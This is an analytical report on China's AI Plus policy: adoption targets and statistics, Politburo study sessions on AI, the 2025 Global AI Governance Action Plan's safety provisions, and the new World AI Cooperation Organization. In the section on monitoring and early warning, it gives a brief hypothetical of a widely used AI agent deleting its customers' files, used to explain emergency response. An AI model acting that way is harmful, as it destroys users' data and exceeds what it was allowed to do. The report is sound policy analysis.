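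**Pilot bases test AI tools before other companies adopt them.** A pilot base is a shared site for the stage between a laboratory result and full production. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that China has more than 30 for AI. One, in the eastern city of Jinan, specialises in industrial software, the programs engineers use to design products and control machines. The company that runs it plans 20 demonstration scenarios. A small manufacturer that could not afford its own trials can then adopt a tool the base has already tested.

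**Public money makes adopting AI cheaper and less risky.** The State Council asked for more government funding, "patient" capital that can wait for returns, procurement rules that favour AI, ways to share losses, and tolerance of failed trials. Ministries have added more specific measures, including "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" that local governments can give to firms. These cover part of a firm's bill for computing or for using a model. Other policies encourage the purchase of the first units of a new machine or the first version of a program, because the first buyer takes the biggest risk that the product won't work.

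### Manufacturing

Manufacturing has the most detailed plan. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the industry ministry wrote with seven other agencies, sets these goals for 2027:

| Item | Goal for 2027 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
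| Typical scenarios in wide use | 500 |
| Benchmark enterprises | 1,000 |
| Globally influential firms that lead an ecosystem | 2 to 3 |

The ministry attached guidance for individual industries. It advises steel companies, for instance, to build models of the whole production process that monitor equipment, adjust settings, predict product quality and trace defects to their source. China Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, already has an AI controller that manages a furnace from mixing the raw materials to removing the slag. Science and Technology Daily reports a gain of tens of millions of yuan a year. That is a substantial amount for one plant but very little for a company of Baowu's size, so the effect on the industry depends on how many furnaces get such a controller.

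Cities then turn the plan into their own targets. Chongqing's economic commission (2025), in *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”实施方案*, aims for 30 "industry brains", 40 "future factories" and 40 smart factories in the top two national grades by 2027. It also aims for 90% of larger firms to have digital design tools and 75% of key production steps to run under numerical control. Those two percentages measure ordinary computerisation, much of which doesn't need AI.

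By mid-2026, a minority of Chinese manufacturers used AI. MIIT's chief engineer said in July that the share was over 30% among "above-scale" manufacturers, according to 第一财经's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). Above-scale firms have annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so the figure excludes smaller ones. In September a state research centre put the adoption rate of AI in manufacturing's key scenarios at 34.2%, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before, according to 马 and 汪's *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (2026). Only 10.6% of above-scale manufacturers were using large models. The rest of the AI in factories is presumably older and narrower, such as cameras that spot flaws.

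The leading plants use AI far more than the average plant. Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reports that smart factories in the top grade use AI in over 70% of work settings. The number of smart factories also depends on the grade. At the NDRC's November press conference, Wang Ruomeng put the number at more than 56,000, according to state television's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), covering the same event, reports more than 10,000 "advanced-level" factories.

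Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale use of AI in manufacturing are factories' need for very reliable systems, their strict data requirements, the differences between their production lines, and the high cost of projects, rather than the models themselves. If he is right, a much better model from an American laboratory would not by itself put American factories ahead, and Beijing has a practical reason to focus on adoption. But Yang also said that AI's short-term contribution to growth would depend on investment in computing infrastructure, so officials who want growth from AI soon have a reason to build data centres, whatever they think about AGI.

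Data centres built for diffusion can also train models. A centre with 2,000 Chinese-made AI chips opened in Wuxi, near Shanghai, in June 2026 and was running at full capacity within three months. Training made up over 62% of its business, according to *人工智能赋能千行百业* (*People's Daily*, 2026). Two thousand chips are far too few for a frontier run, and much of the work may be adapting existing models to particular industries. MIIT's manufacturing plan also serves both purposes. Its first item is computing power, and its first example of a technology to master is the high-end training chip. In August a vice-minister again listed training chips first for the next five years, along with "world models", which simulate how physical surroundings respond to actions.

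### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026. The plan ranks above Document No. 11 and makes AI Plus a commitment for the rest of the decade. Planners want AI used in science, industry, culture, public welfare and government, and want China to seize "strategic advantages" in industrial applications. They also confirm several of the tools described above, including pilot bases, government purchases of computing services, and cheaper computing for small firms.

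The plan covers the frontier in more detail than Document No. 11 did. Its chapter on computing, algorithms and data, which comes before the one on applications, calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters and for more efficient ways to train models. AI is the first item in a separate list of frontier technologies, and its entry begins with high-performance chips. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a promise of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other fields. The plan's section on core technologies lists integrated circuits first among the areas covered by that promise, followed by machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing.

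The plan also mentions general AI (AGI), in a single clause that encourages exploring paths towards it. The rest of the sentence is about agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One clause is weak evidence of a national project, but it means that Gong's observation about Document No. 11 no longer holds for Chinese planning as a whole.

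Before the plan came out, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, predicted this combination of massive support for semiconductors and AI diffusion in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. She cited a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for chip companies. She also wrote that Beijing presents AI both as a global public good and as "the ultimate weapon in international competition".

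### What "over 80%" counts

In late 2026, officials describe AI Plus as a success. The most striking figure is the NDRC's claim that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries has passed 80%. Wang Ruomeng gave the figure on 7 July 2026, and Xinhua was still repeating it on 1 December. Neither Xinhua nor 朱 and 张 explain which industries are "key" or what the 80% is a share of.

The number is hard to reconcile with MIIT's figure for manufacturers, which is less than half as large, unless the two agencies are counting different things. For example, if the 300 largest firms in an industry of 1,000 use AI and produce 80% of its output, penetration is 30% when measured by number of firms and 80% when measured by those firms' output. If they use AI in only a quarter of their production, 20% of the industry's output is made with AI. An agency could also get a high figure by surveying only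 leading companies, or by counting an industry as penetrated once some of its firms use AI.

The published figures measure at least five things:

| Figure (2026) | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | AI in "key industries", with no unit given | 朱 and 张; Xinhua |
| Over 50% | People who use generative AI, more than 700 million | *People's Daily* |
| 34.2% | AI in key manufacturing scenarios | 马 and 汪 |
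| Over 30% | Above-scale manufacturers that use any AI | 第一财经 |
| 10.6% | Above-scale manufacturers that use large models | 马 and 汪 |

The research centre's manufacturing report found that 86.3% of firms had digitised research and design and 81.4% had digitised management. These are the only shares near 80% in the report, and both are for ordinary digital tools. This does not prove that the NDRC counted such tools as AI, but a definition loose enough to include them would produce a similar figure.

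The NDRC's figure also does not show that China has met its 2027 target early, because Document No. 11 sets that target for devices, agents and other applications, while the 80% refers to industries. The figure was "over 80%" in both July and December, even though Wang expected AI-related industries to grow by more than 30% over the year.

All these Chinese figures come from the government or bodies close to it, which have a reason to report success. This makes the low figures more believable, since an agency under pressure to show progress gains little from announcing that about nine in ten larger manufacturers don't use large models. Surveys of companies' intentions are weaker evidence of adoption. At Davos, the moderator, from China's state television, said that 87% of Chinese companies planned to increase their spending on AI, but she gave no source, and even companies that barely use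 AI can plan to spend more on it.

Zhou's 13% for AI use in the EU is a share of companies, so MIIT's 30% is a better match for it than the NDRC's 80%. The sixfold gap between the NDRC's figure and the EU's mostly reflects different definitions. Even MIIT's figure is not fully comparable, because it covers only manufacturers above a certain size, and large firms generally adopt new technology sooner than small ones. The 30% and 13% figures are consistent with a Chinese lead over Europe, but they cannot show the size of any such lead.

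Other figures are firmer evidence of growth, though more in supply than in use. The *People's Daily* expected the core AI industry's output to exceed 750 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, well above the 2017 plan's goal for the whole of 2025. AI office agents were getting over 20 million visits a month. These figures leave little doubt that AI is spreading quickly in China, but they do not support the claim that four-fifths of key industry already runs on it.

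### Waste, box-ticking and signals

Because their superiors have not defined the 70% adoption target, local officials can choose whichever measure is easiest to raise. They can relabel old automation as AI, open a showroom, or buy AI agents that nobody uses. Competition between cities adds to the pressure. Chongqing's first plan promised to meet the national target a year early, which would require the city to report results a year early too. Arcesati observes that "cash-strapped" local governments are joining in while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Governments could therefore spend money they can't spare on firms that would fail without it.

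Some Chinese officials and experts have the same concern. In its manufacturing plan, MIIT tells companies to avoid "rat race" competition, the Chinese term for many similar firms wearing one another down. Zhu Keli, who heads an economic research institute in Beijing, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because their gains are measurable. He wanted education, health care and government to progress steadily, without rushing to join in or favoring concepts over results.

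The usual reply is that the percentages were never meant as measurements. Arcesati herself accepts this, calling them aspirational and noting that some observers see them as signals to officials and firms about where the centre wants their effort to go. The sector and provincial plans contain the instructions that people can act on. On this view, a precise definition might even do harm, because a farming county and a port city need different kinds of AI, and the State Council told both to adapt the policy to local conditions. A bank deciding on a loan or a student choosing a degree can respond to "over 90% by 2030" without knowing what it is a percentage of.

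The reply explains why Beijing would publish such numbers, and ministries and cities quickly produced their own plans, which suggests that they understood the signal. But if the 70% target was only a signal, it can't be used to test success, and an announcement in 2027 that China has passed it will be weak evidence of how factories work. MIIT seems to have noticed this problem, since its manufacturing plan calls for a system of metrics to monitor and evaluate the use of AI.

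Arcesati suggests that a better test is whether output per worker rises in each industry. This is close to Xi's own standard of higher total factor productivity, and officials cannot meet it just by distributing phones. But any gains may take years to appear, as they did with computers, and until then Beijing will have to judge AI Plus by counts of factories, agents and scenarios.

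## What Xi Jinping told the Politburo about AI

Xi Jinping gave the Politburo instructions on AI at a study session on 25 April 2025, four months before the State Council issued Document No. 11. It was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one on 31 October 2018. The readouts of the two sessions carry more authority than any ministry's plan.

### How a study session works

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting, according to the translator's notes in the English version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The members hold a discussion between the expert's lecture and Xi's speech. The official list at People's Daily Online includes four sessions since October 2022 at which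 only members spoke, although according to the notes there is always an outside expert. Some lecturers are also insiders, such as the one from the military's Joint Staff Department who spoke at a 2024 session on border, coastal and air defence.

The readout leaves out most of what happens. In April 2025, it covered the lecture and discussion in two sentences: Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, explained the subject and made recommendations, and the members listened carefully and held a discussion. People's Daily Online has nearly the same two sentences for sessions on employment, religion and disaster relief, so readers learn nothing about this one from them. The public did not learn what Zheng recommended, what the members asked or whether anyone disagreed.

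The rest of the readout paraphrases Xi. Xinhua's summary was the fullest public account when DigiChina collected its specialists' comments a week after the AI session. *Qiushi* sometimes prints a full speech later, as it did with the January 2024 speech.

Officials treat such a summary as an order. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders scrambling within days to show that they agreed with what it calls Xi's "not-so-new" priorities.

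### The sessions of 2018 and 2025

Gao Wen of Peking University gave the 2018 lecture. According to DigiChina, he also sat on the committee advising the government on how to carry out the 2017 AI plan. By 2025 the setting had changed. The United States and its allies had restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released models that impressed foreign specialists.

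| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | "Deep integration" with the economy and society; the initiative in technological competition | Changing production and daily life; upgrading old industries and opening up new ones |
| Self-reliance | China's own core technologies | High-end chips and basic software, in a system under China's control |
| Applications | Part of AI's integration with the economy | "Application-oriented" in the headline; use of China's data, factories and large market |
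| Risk | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | The same phrase, plus "unprecedented" risks, faster lawmaking, and monitoring, warning and response |
| Other countries | Rivals in technology | Partners in setting rules; poorer countries that need help with AI |

Xi linked AI to both economic development and international rivalry from the first session. According to CCP Watch (2018), he asked for good planning, clear tasks and AI's deep integration with economic and social development. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a summary from an Indian research centre, quotes him calling faster AI development a starting point for "winning the initiative in international technological competition". Bishop (2018), writing in the China newsletter Sinocism on the day of the session, concluded that the Party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future and expected the winner to gain huge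 economic, social and military advantages.

Xi therefore wanted both growth and a lead over other countries at each session, and did not shift from one goal to the other. Helen Toner of CSET told DigiChina that she was most struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had changed so much.

The biggest change was in the passage on other countries. The 2025 readout ends with a whole paragraph on helping the Global South, aligning technical standards and treating AI as a possible "international public good". The paragraph may also have had a competitive purpose. Sinocism called it a smart response to a draft American rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing. Countries in the lower tiers would have had reason to consider a Chinese offer.

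### What "application-oriented" means

The headline of the 2025 readout calls for China to rely on itself, be "application-oriented" (突出应用导向), and develop AI in a healthy and orderly way. The verb 突出 means to make something stand out. CSIS translates it as "highlight", while *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, uses "prioritize". The difference matters because a government can highlight applications without ranking them above research. The full phrase appears only in the headline and the opening paragraph, and Xinhua did not define it.

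Xi's detailed instructions begin with research. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and a concentration of the country's resources on high-end chips and foundational software (the programs that other software runs on, such as operating systems). He turned only afterward to China's strengths in applying AI, which he listed as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use the technology and a huge market.

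He also told officials to face China's gaps squarely. CSET's English translation doesn't make clear which gaps he meant. It lacks the preceding sentence, which appears in the Chinese text in Sinocism and places the "shortcomings" in basic theory and key core technologies. Xi was thus admitting weakness at the frontier, and he did not mention slow adoption.

Analysts can read these passages in two ways. In the first, applications are the goal and frontier technology is a means to it. A steelmaker can't depend on AI if Washington can cut off the processors, so even a government that cared only about factories would want its own chips. Kristy Loke, who told DigiChina that China expects to win through adoption, traces the idea to Xi's "Four Orientations" of 2020, which she interprets as an instruction to scientists to put economic value first. She thinks this is why Beijing responded to ChatGPT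 with market reforms and wider access to computing and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen companies pursuing AGI.

Beijing may instead want both wide use of AI and a leading position in the technology itself. The best evidence for this is Xi's call to "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation. Xi said this depends on breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and he did not mention adoption in that sentence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks China's leaders probably see falling behind in AI as a threat to the country's existence. He adds that they increasingly believe the United States is racing towards AGI to gain and use a decisive advantage over China.

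The demand for chips fits either interpretation, since serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of good processors. Xi's call for companies to lead innovation also fits both. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes it as the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led innovation, after decades in which universities and state institutes led. Companies tend to build what they can sell, which favours applications, but some, such as DeepSeek, also train advanced models.

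Basic theory is harder to explain as merely a means. A hospital that adopts an AI model gains nothing if the theory behind the model is Chinese, and much of that theory is openly published. The text therefore supports the second interpretation somewhat better. If that interpretation is right, Beijing has more to lose from a rival's secret training run than "application-oriented" suggests.

Still, "superiority" is a strong translation of 优势, the ordinary Chinese word for an advantage. The readout's opening paragraph uses the same word for the strengths of China's system of mobilising national resources. Sinocism translates the phrase as "gain the advantage", and Cao uses "competitive edge". A country can have a competitive edge in AI, as in cars or batteries, without being able to impose its will on other countries.

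### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He then asked for faster work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

The three parts form a sequence. If a widely used AI agent began deleting its customers' files, monitoring would detect the fault, early warning would alert other users and the authorities before it spread, and emergency response would determine who could order the developer to switch the agent off. This example is hypothetical. Xinhua's summary includes no scenario, and it does not name an agency to run the systems, a level of danger that would trigger them or a date by which they should exist. The instruction is also domestic and does not mention checks by one country on another's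 AI training.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote in DigiChina that China's leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before. They also found it unusual for such a high-level text to spend a whole paragraph on safety, which often gets only a sentence or two. The exact wording about monitoring, warning and response was new as well. But Xi was giving more prominence to an idea that officials already had, since similar mechanisms appeared in the ethics guidelines of 2021 and in the National Emergency Response Plan as revised in February 2025, two months before the session.

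The specialists disagreed about how much would follow. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the instructions as a sign of imminent regulation, but Wagner and Zhou were less sure because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Their caution has held up fairly well for legislation. On 3 November 2026, over eighteen months after Xi asked for faster lawmaking, the NDRC was still only promising to speed up a comprehensive AI law. Lower-level rules and technical standards can advance without such a law, so the delay doesn't show whether Xi's other requests were met.

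Toner pointed out that the readout does not mention generative AI, large language models (the technology behind chatbots), reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. Wagner and Zhou added that it identifies no specific danger. They thought Politburo members had plausibly discussed risks from the most advanced systems, though this is unconfirmed, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly write about them.

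Toner saw the choice of lecturer as further evidence that the newest AI did not especially interest the Politburo. Zheng made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, which long predate chatbots. This lends Toner's view some support, but Zheng was also an obvious person to invite. According to Geopolitechs, he is a former president of his university and co-founded China's first AI research institute in 1986. The organisers may have wanted a senior figure whatever his speciality, and he could have lectured on topics outside it.

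### Sessions since April 2025

The Politburo does not appear to have held a third session on AI. The list at People's Daily Online, which runs to April 2026, records five sessions after Zheng's lecture, none of them about AI. This is only weak evidence of fading interest, because the Politburo rarely returns to a subject quickly, and more than six years passed between the first two AI sessions. Xi has also spoken about AI elsewhere. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) covers his remarks of July 2026.

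Three later sessions came close to the subject:

- **November 2025, control of the internet.** In its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, CSET concludes that Xi sees AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.
- **January 2026, future industries.** CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reports that Xi told officials to build on China's comparative advantages and make steady progress. The examples in Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) include nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Trivium also counts about a quarter of this Politburo's sessions as being on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.
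- **July 2026, defence.** Xi asked for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for the gradual building of an "intelligentised" military system, according to Xinhua.

The State Council also holds study sessions. At one on AI in February 2026, Premier Li Qiang gave the standard economic account, that innovation, industry and applications together foster new quality productive forces, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

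The defence session, held on 30 July 2026, matters most for judging the official framing. Xi used it to make fighting power the basic test of military modernisation. At an ordinary meeting the same day, the Politburo called for deeper work on AI Plus and new forms of the "intelligent economy", according to 第一财经. The leaders thus had both an economic and a military purpose for AI, and each meeting's agenda determined which one the public read about. A readout on AI policy that focuses on industry is therefore poor evidence that the leaders value AI only for industry.

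### What the silence about AGI can show

The absence of AGI from the 2025 readout does not necessarily mean that the leaders don't believe in it. The readout does not mention large language models either, and by then Chinese agencies had spent years writing rules for generative AI. Toner wrote that the leadership clearly knew about these developments but did not want to put them at the centre, at least for an outside audience and perhaps in its own thinking too.

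A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that the leaders take AGI seriously. If they do not, the editors would leave it out of the readout 95% of the time. If they do, the editors would still leave it out 80% of the time, because such texts avoid new technical terms and leaders may not want to reveal their plans. After seeing no mention of AGI, the analyst should put the chance at:

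*(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 27%*

The estimate falls by only about three points. A mention of AGI would have raised it to about 63%, because on these assumptions the editors would include the term four times as often if the leaders took AGI seriously. This is why analysts paid attention when the 15th Five-Year Plan included a single clause on AGI in March 2026. There is disagreement about whether that clause reflects a serious effort. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute had already argued in DigiChina's forum that Chinese policymakers seemed to tacitly support AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safeguards.

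According to the readouts, Xi told the Politburo in both years to get ahead of other countries in AI, and officials had to act on it, so the wish for a lead is well documented. Neither the quoted remarks from 2018 nor the 2025 text describes a lead that would let one state dictate to the rest. Triolo infers from American policy and the timing of the session that Chinese leaders fear an American attempt to gain such a lead. Even if he is right, they may not believe that AGI would bring that much power. If Washington believes it and cuts off chips as a result, Chinese companies lose the chips whatever Xi believes, and he has the same reason to demand domestic ones.

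## The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and AI as an international public good

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an "international public good". The phrase also appears in the opening paragraph of the Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China released on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan's 13 points describe how governments, companies and researchers around the world should develop AI and manage its risks. The plan is not legally binding.

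### What China means by a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can practically keep others from using it. A lighthouse is the textbook example. The eradication of smallpox is an international public good because every country is now safe from the disease, including those that paid nothing. Public goods are prone to free-riding. Each country does best if the others pay, so together they may pay too little.

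The Chinese term, 国际公共产品, is looser. Its last two characters mean "product", and officials use the term for things China offers that other countries can take up. An article in People's Daily (2026) calls the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, a popular international public good with over 4,000 projects worth more than a trillion dollars. A railway or a port fails both of the economist's tests, since it can fill up and its owner can turn customers away.

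Officials use the term just as loosely for AI. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the following year's conference, said that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He then listed a UN resolution, a plan for training and other help, a cooperation initiative and a new international organisation. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, adds open-source models, digital infrastructure and industrial uses of AI. Only some of these offers would satisfy an economist:

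| What China offers | Does one country's use leave less for others? | Can China exclude a country? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (parameters) that anyone can download | No | Hardly, once they are online |
| A published technical standard | No | Hardly |
| A weather-warning system for 30 countries | Very little | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 training places | Yes | Yes |

Protection from a dangerous AI system would be a purer public good than most of these. If governments prevented a global accident, every country would benefit, whether or not it had helped. But each government might also be tempted to continue risky training while the others held back, so they would all want a way to check on one another. The Chinese usage suggests a relationship between a donor and its recipients, who have much less need for inspectors.

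### The 13 points by subject

The table sorts the points by their main subject. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | Points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in industry, society and public services | 1, 3, 9 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 1 |
| Open source | 5 | 1 |
| Data | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity building (helping poorer countries gain skills and equipment) | 12 | 1 |
| Joint innovation | 2 | 1 |
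| Energy and the environment | 7 | 1 |
| Technical standards | 8 | 1 |
| UN bodies and other forums | 11, 13 | 2 |
| Safety | 10 | 1 |

Seven of the 13 points are mainly about adoption, infrastructure, open source, data or capacity building. Only Point 10 is mainly about safety, but it is among the longest, and safety or security comes up in seven other points. Point 9, for instance, includes a call for regular safety assessments of the AI that governments use in hospitals, schools and transport.

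Still, most of the text closely resembles China's domestic policy. Point 2 mentions AI Plus, and point 3 covers AI in factories, farms, shops and clinics. Point 4 calls for more clean power, networks, computing power and data centres, and for helping poorer countries use them. Point 6 supports both the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and privacy protection, but does not explain which takes priority when they conflict.

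### Safety in point 10

Point 10 begins with timely risk assessment, followed by measures to prevent or respond to the risks found. The stated goal is a safety framework that most countries recognise.

It then proposes "categorized and tiered management", which means sorting AI systems by type and degree of danger and applying stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. For example, a regulator might leave a photo filter alone, require tests for a program that reads X-rays, and require a licence for one that controls a power station. The plan does not specify how to separate the tiers. A regulator could rank systems by use, as in these examples, by ability, or by the computing power used to train them. Only a ranking by ability or computing power would single out a frontier model that nobody has yet put to use.

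The plan also calls for a system to test and evaluate risks, but it does not specify a tester or a pass mark, or make a model's release depend on the result. Its provisions on information sharing and emergency response extend to other countries the monitoring and warning that Xi had requested at home in April, but they do not oblige any country to report a dangerous fault.

The last specific tool is traceability for AI services. If a forged video of a finance minister caused a run on a bank, hidden marks in the file or a company's records could lead investigators to the service that made it, and then to the customer. Traceability works only once a service exists, so it would not reveal a secret training run.

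Traceability also conflicts with the open-source measures in point 5. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on a private computer, where no company keeps records, and can often remove the hidden marks. The plan calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities but does not address this conflict. The problem grows as open models improve. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

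### Mutual recognition in point 12

Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country's regulator accepts the results of another country's tests. If a Chinese laboratory had approved a program for reading X-rays, a Kenyan hospital could buy it without waiting for a second set of tests in Nairobi. The seller would save money, and a country with few AI specialists would not need its own testing laboratory. The plan lists the idea among ways to help developing countries, alongside joint laboratories, training and events that match AI suppliers with buyers.

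Mutual recognition works only if regulators trust one another's laboratories. They sometimes build that trust by agreeing on test methods or auditing each other's staff, and Chinese and American testers could learn a lot from doing the same. But mutual recognition covers products that a developer submits for approval. A government worried about a rival's hidden training run has no submission to examine and does not want to rely on the rival's word.

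### No thresholds, training limits or inspections

A limit on frontier training would probably start from a computing threshold, which is an amount of calculation above which special rules apply. The European Union's AI Act has one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the total for a given run:

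*operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × training time in seconds*

For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 60 days, carry out about 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

The Action Plan has no threshold, no ceiling on training and no right for anyone to enter a data centre. Its passages on computing are about expanding capacity. Point 4 proposes a "unified computing power standard system", and common units would make a limit easier to write. However, the plan lists this system among measures to make digital infrastructure in different countries work together.

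These omissions are only weak evidence that Beijing would reject limits. Arms-control clauses are unlikely in a plan that invites the whole world to use AI, and other governments were not proposing ceilings on training at the time either. Yao notes that the international AI summits in Paris and India moved away from safety towards investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The omissions do mean that the plan offers no ready-made method for checking a rival.

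### The sovereignty clause

The plan's preamble lists "respecting national sovereignty" among its principles. Point 11, on UN agreements, repeats this and adds respect for "developmental differences". Chinese diplomats generally use such language to mean that each government chooses its own rules and that outsiders should not attach political conditions to technology or aid. Applied to AI, this would mean that each government decides which models may operate in its territory, what they may tell users and where the data stays. Respect for developmental differences lets a poorer country regulate later or more lightly than a rich one.

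The principle has spread beyond Chinese documents. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which that group, whose members include China, Russia and India, promises to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". Governments that had no part in writing Western AI rules have reason to favor it. So does the Chinese Communist Party, because the principle also protects its control over what chatbots tell people in China.

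In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan points to a limit of the sovereignty principle. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort. Because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, it would not accept that the principle applies there.

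The clause does not rule out inspections, since a state that consents by treaty to foreign inspectors in its data centres is exercising its sovereignty. But the clause gives Chinese negotiators a ready objection to any check they consider too intrusive, and it makes inspection without consent unacceptable from the start.

### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's 2026 speech

The Action Plan built on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. That shorter text proposed managing AI in tiers based on risk and supported UN talks on an international institution for AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building, and China published an action plan on the same subject. In 2025 China added the Global AI Governance Action Plan and an initiative to promote AI Plus abroad.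 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new AI organisation on the day the Action Plan appeared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*.

Xi gave his first in-person speech at the conference on 17 July 2026. China published the full text, so outsiders can learn more from it than from the Politburo readouts. He began by comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all standard examples of general-purpose technologies. But he also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", a question that doesn't apply to electricity.

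He made four main points:

1. Countries should share technology so that all industries can benefit from AI.
2. AI must remain safe and under human control.
3. AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity.
4. Governments should work through the UN, agree on common rules soon and help poorer countries catch up.

Safety thus came second, after growth. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety's prominence was part of a subtle but meaningful shift, and suggested that Beijing takes safety more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. In the same part of the speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) connects this complaint with American restrictions on China's access to advanced technology.

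Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is small for its purpose, since 125 countries sharing the places equally would each get eight a year.

The NDRC and other agencies issued an action plan on international AI cooperation the same day. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that it covers eight areas and names five of them: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent. The 2025 plan also covers all five. The NDRC also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries.

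### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments meant to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

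Chatham House counts all of the first 29 members as part of the Global South, a label it extends to Russia. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists Belarus and four Central Asian states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

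China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. China was still working to get the organisation running.

WAICO has three priorities, according to Xinhua's summary from July:

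- **Capacity building**, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology.
- **Practical cooperation**, including matching countries that need AI with suppliers, promoting AI Plus and supporting open-source projects.
- **Support for the UN**, including its development goals and its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

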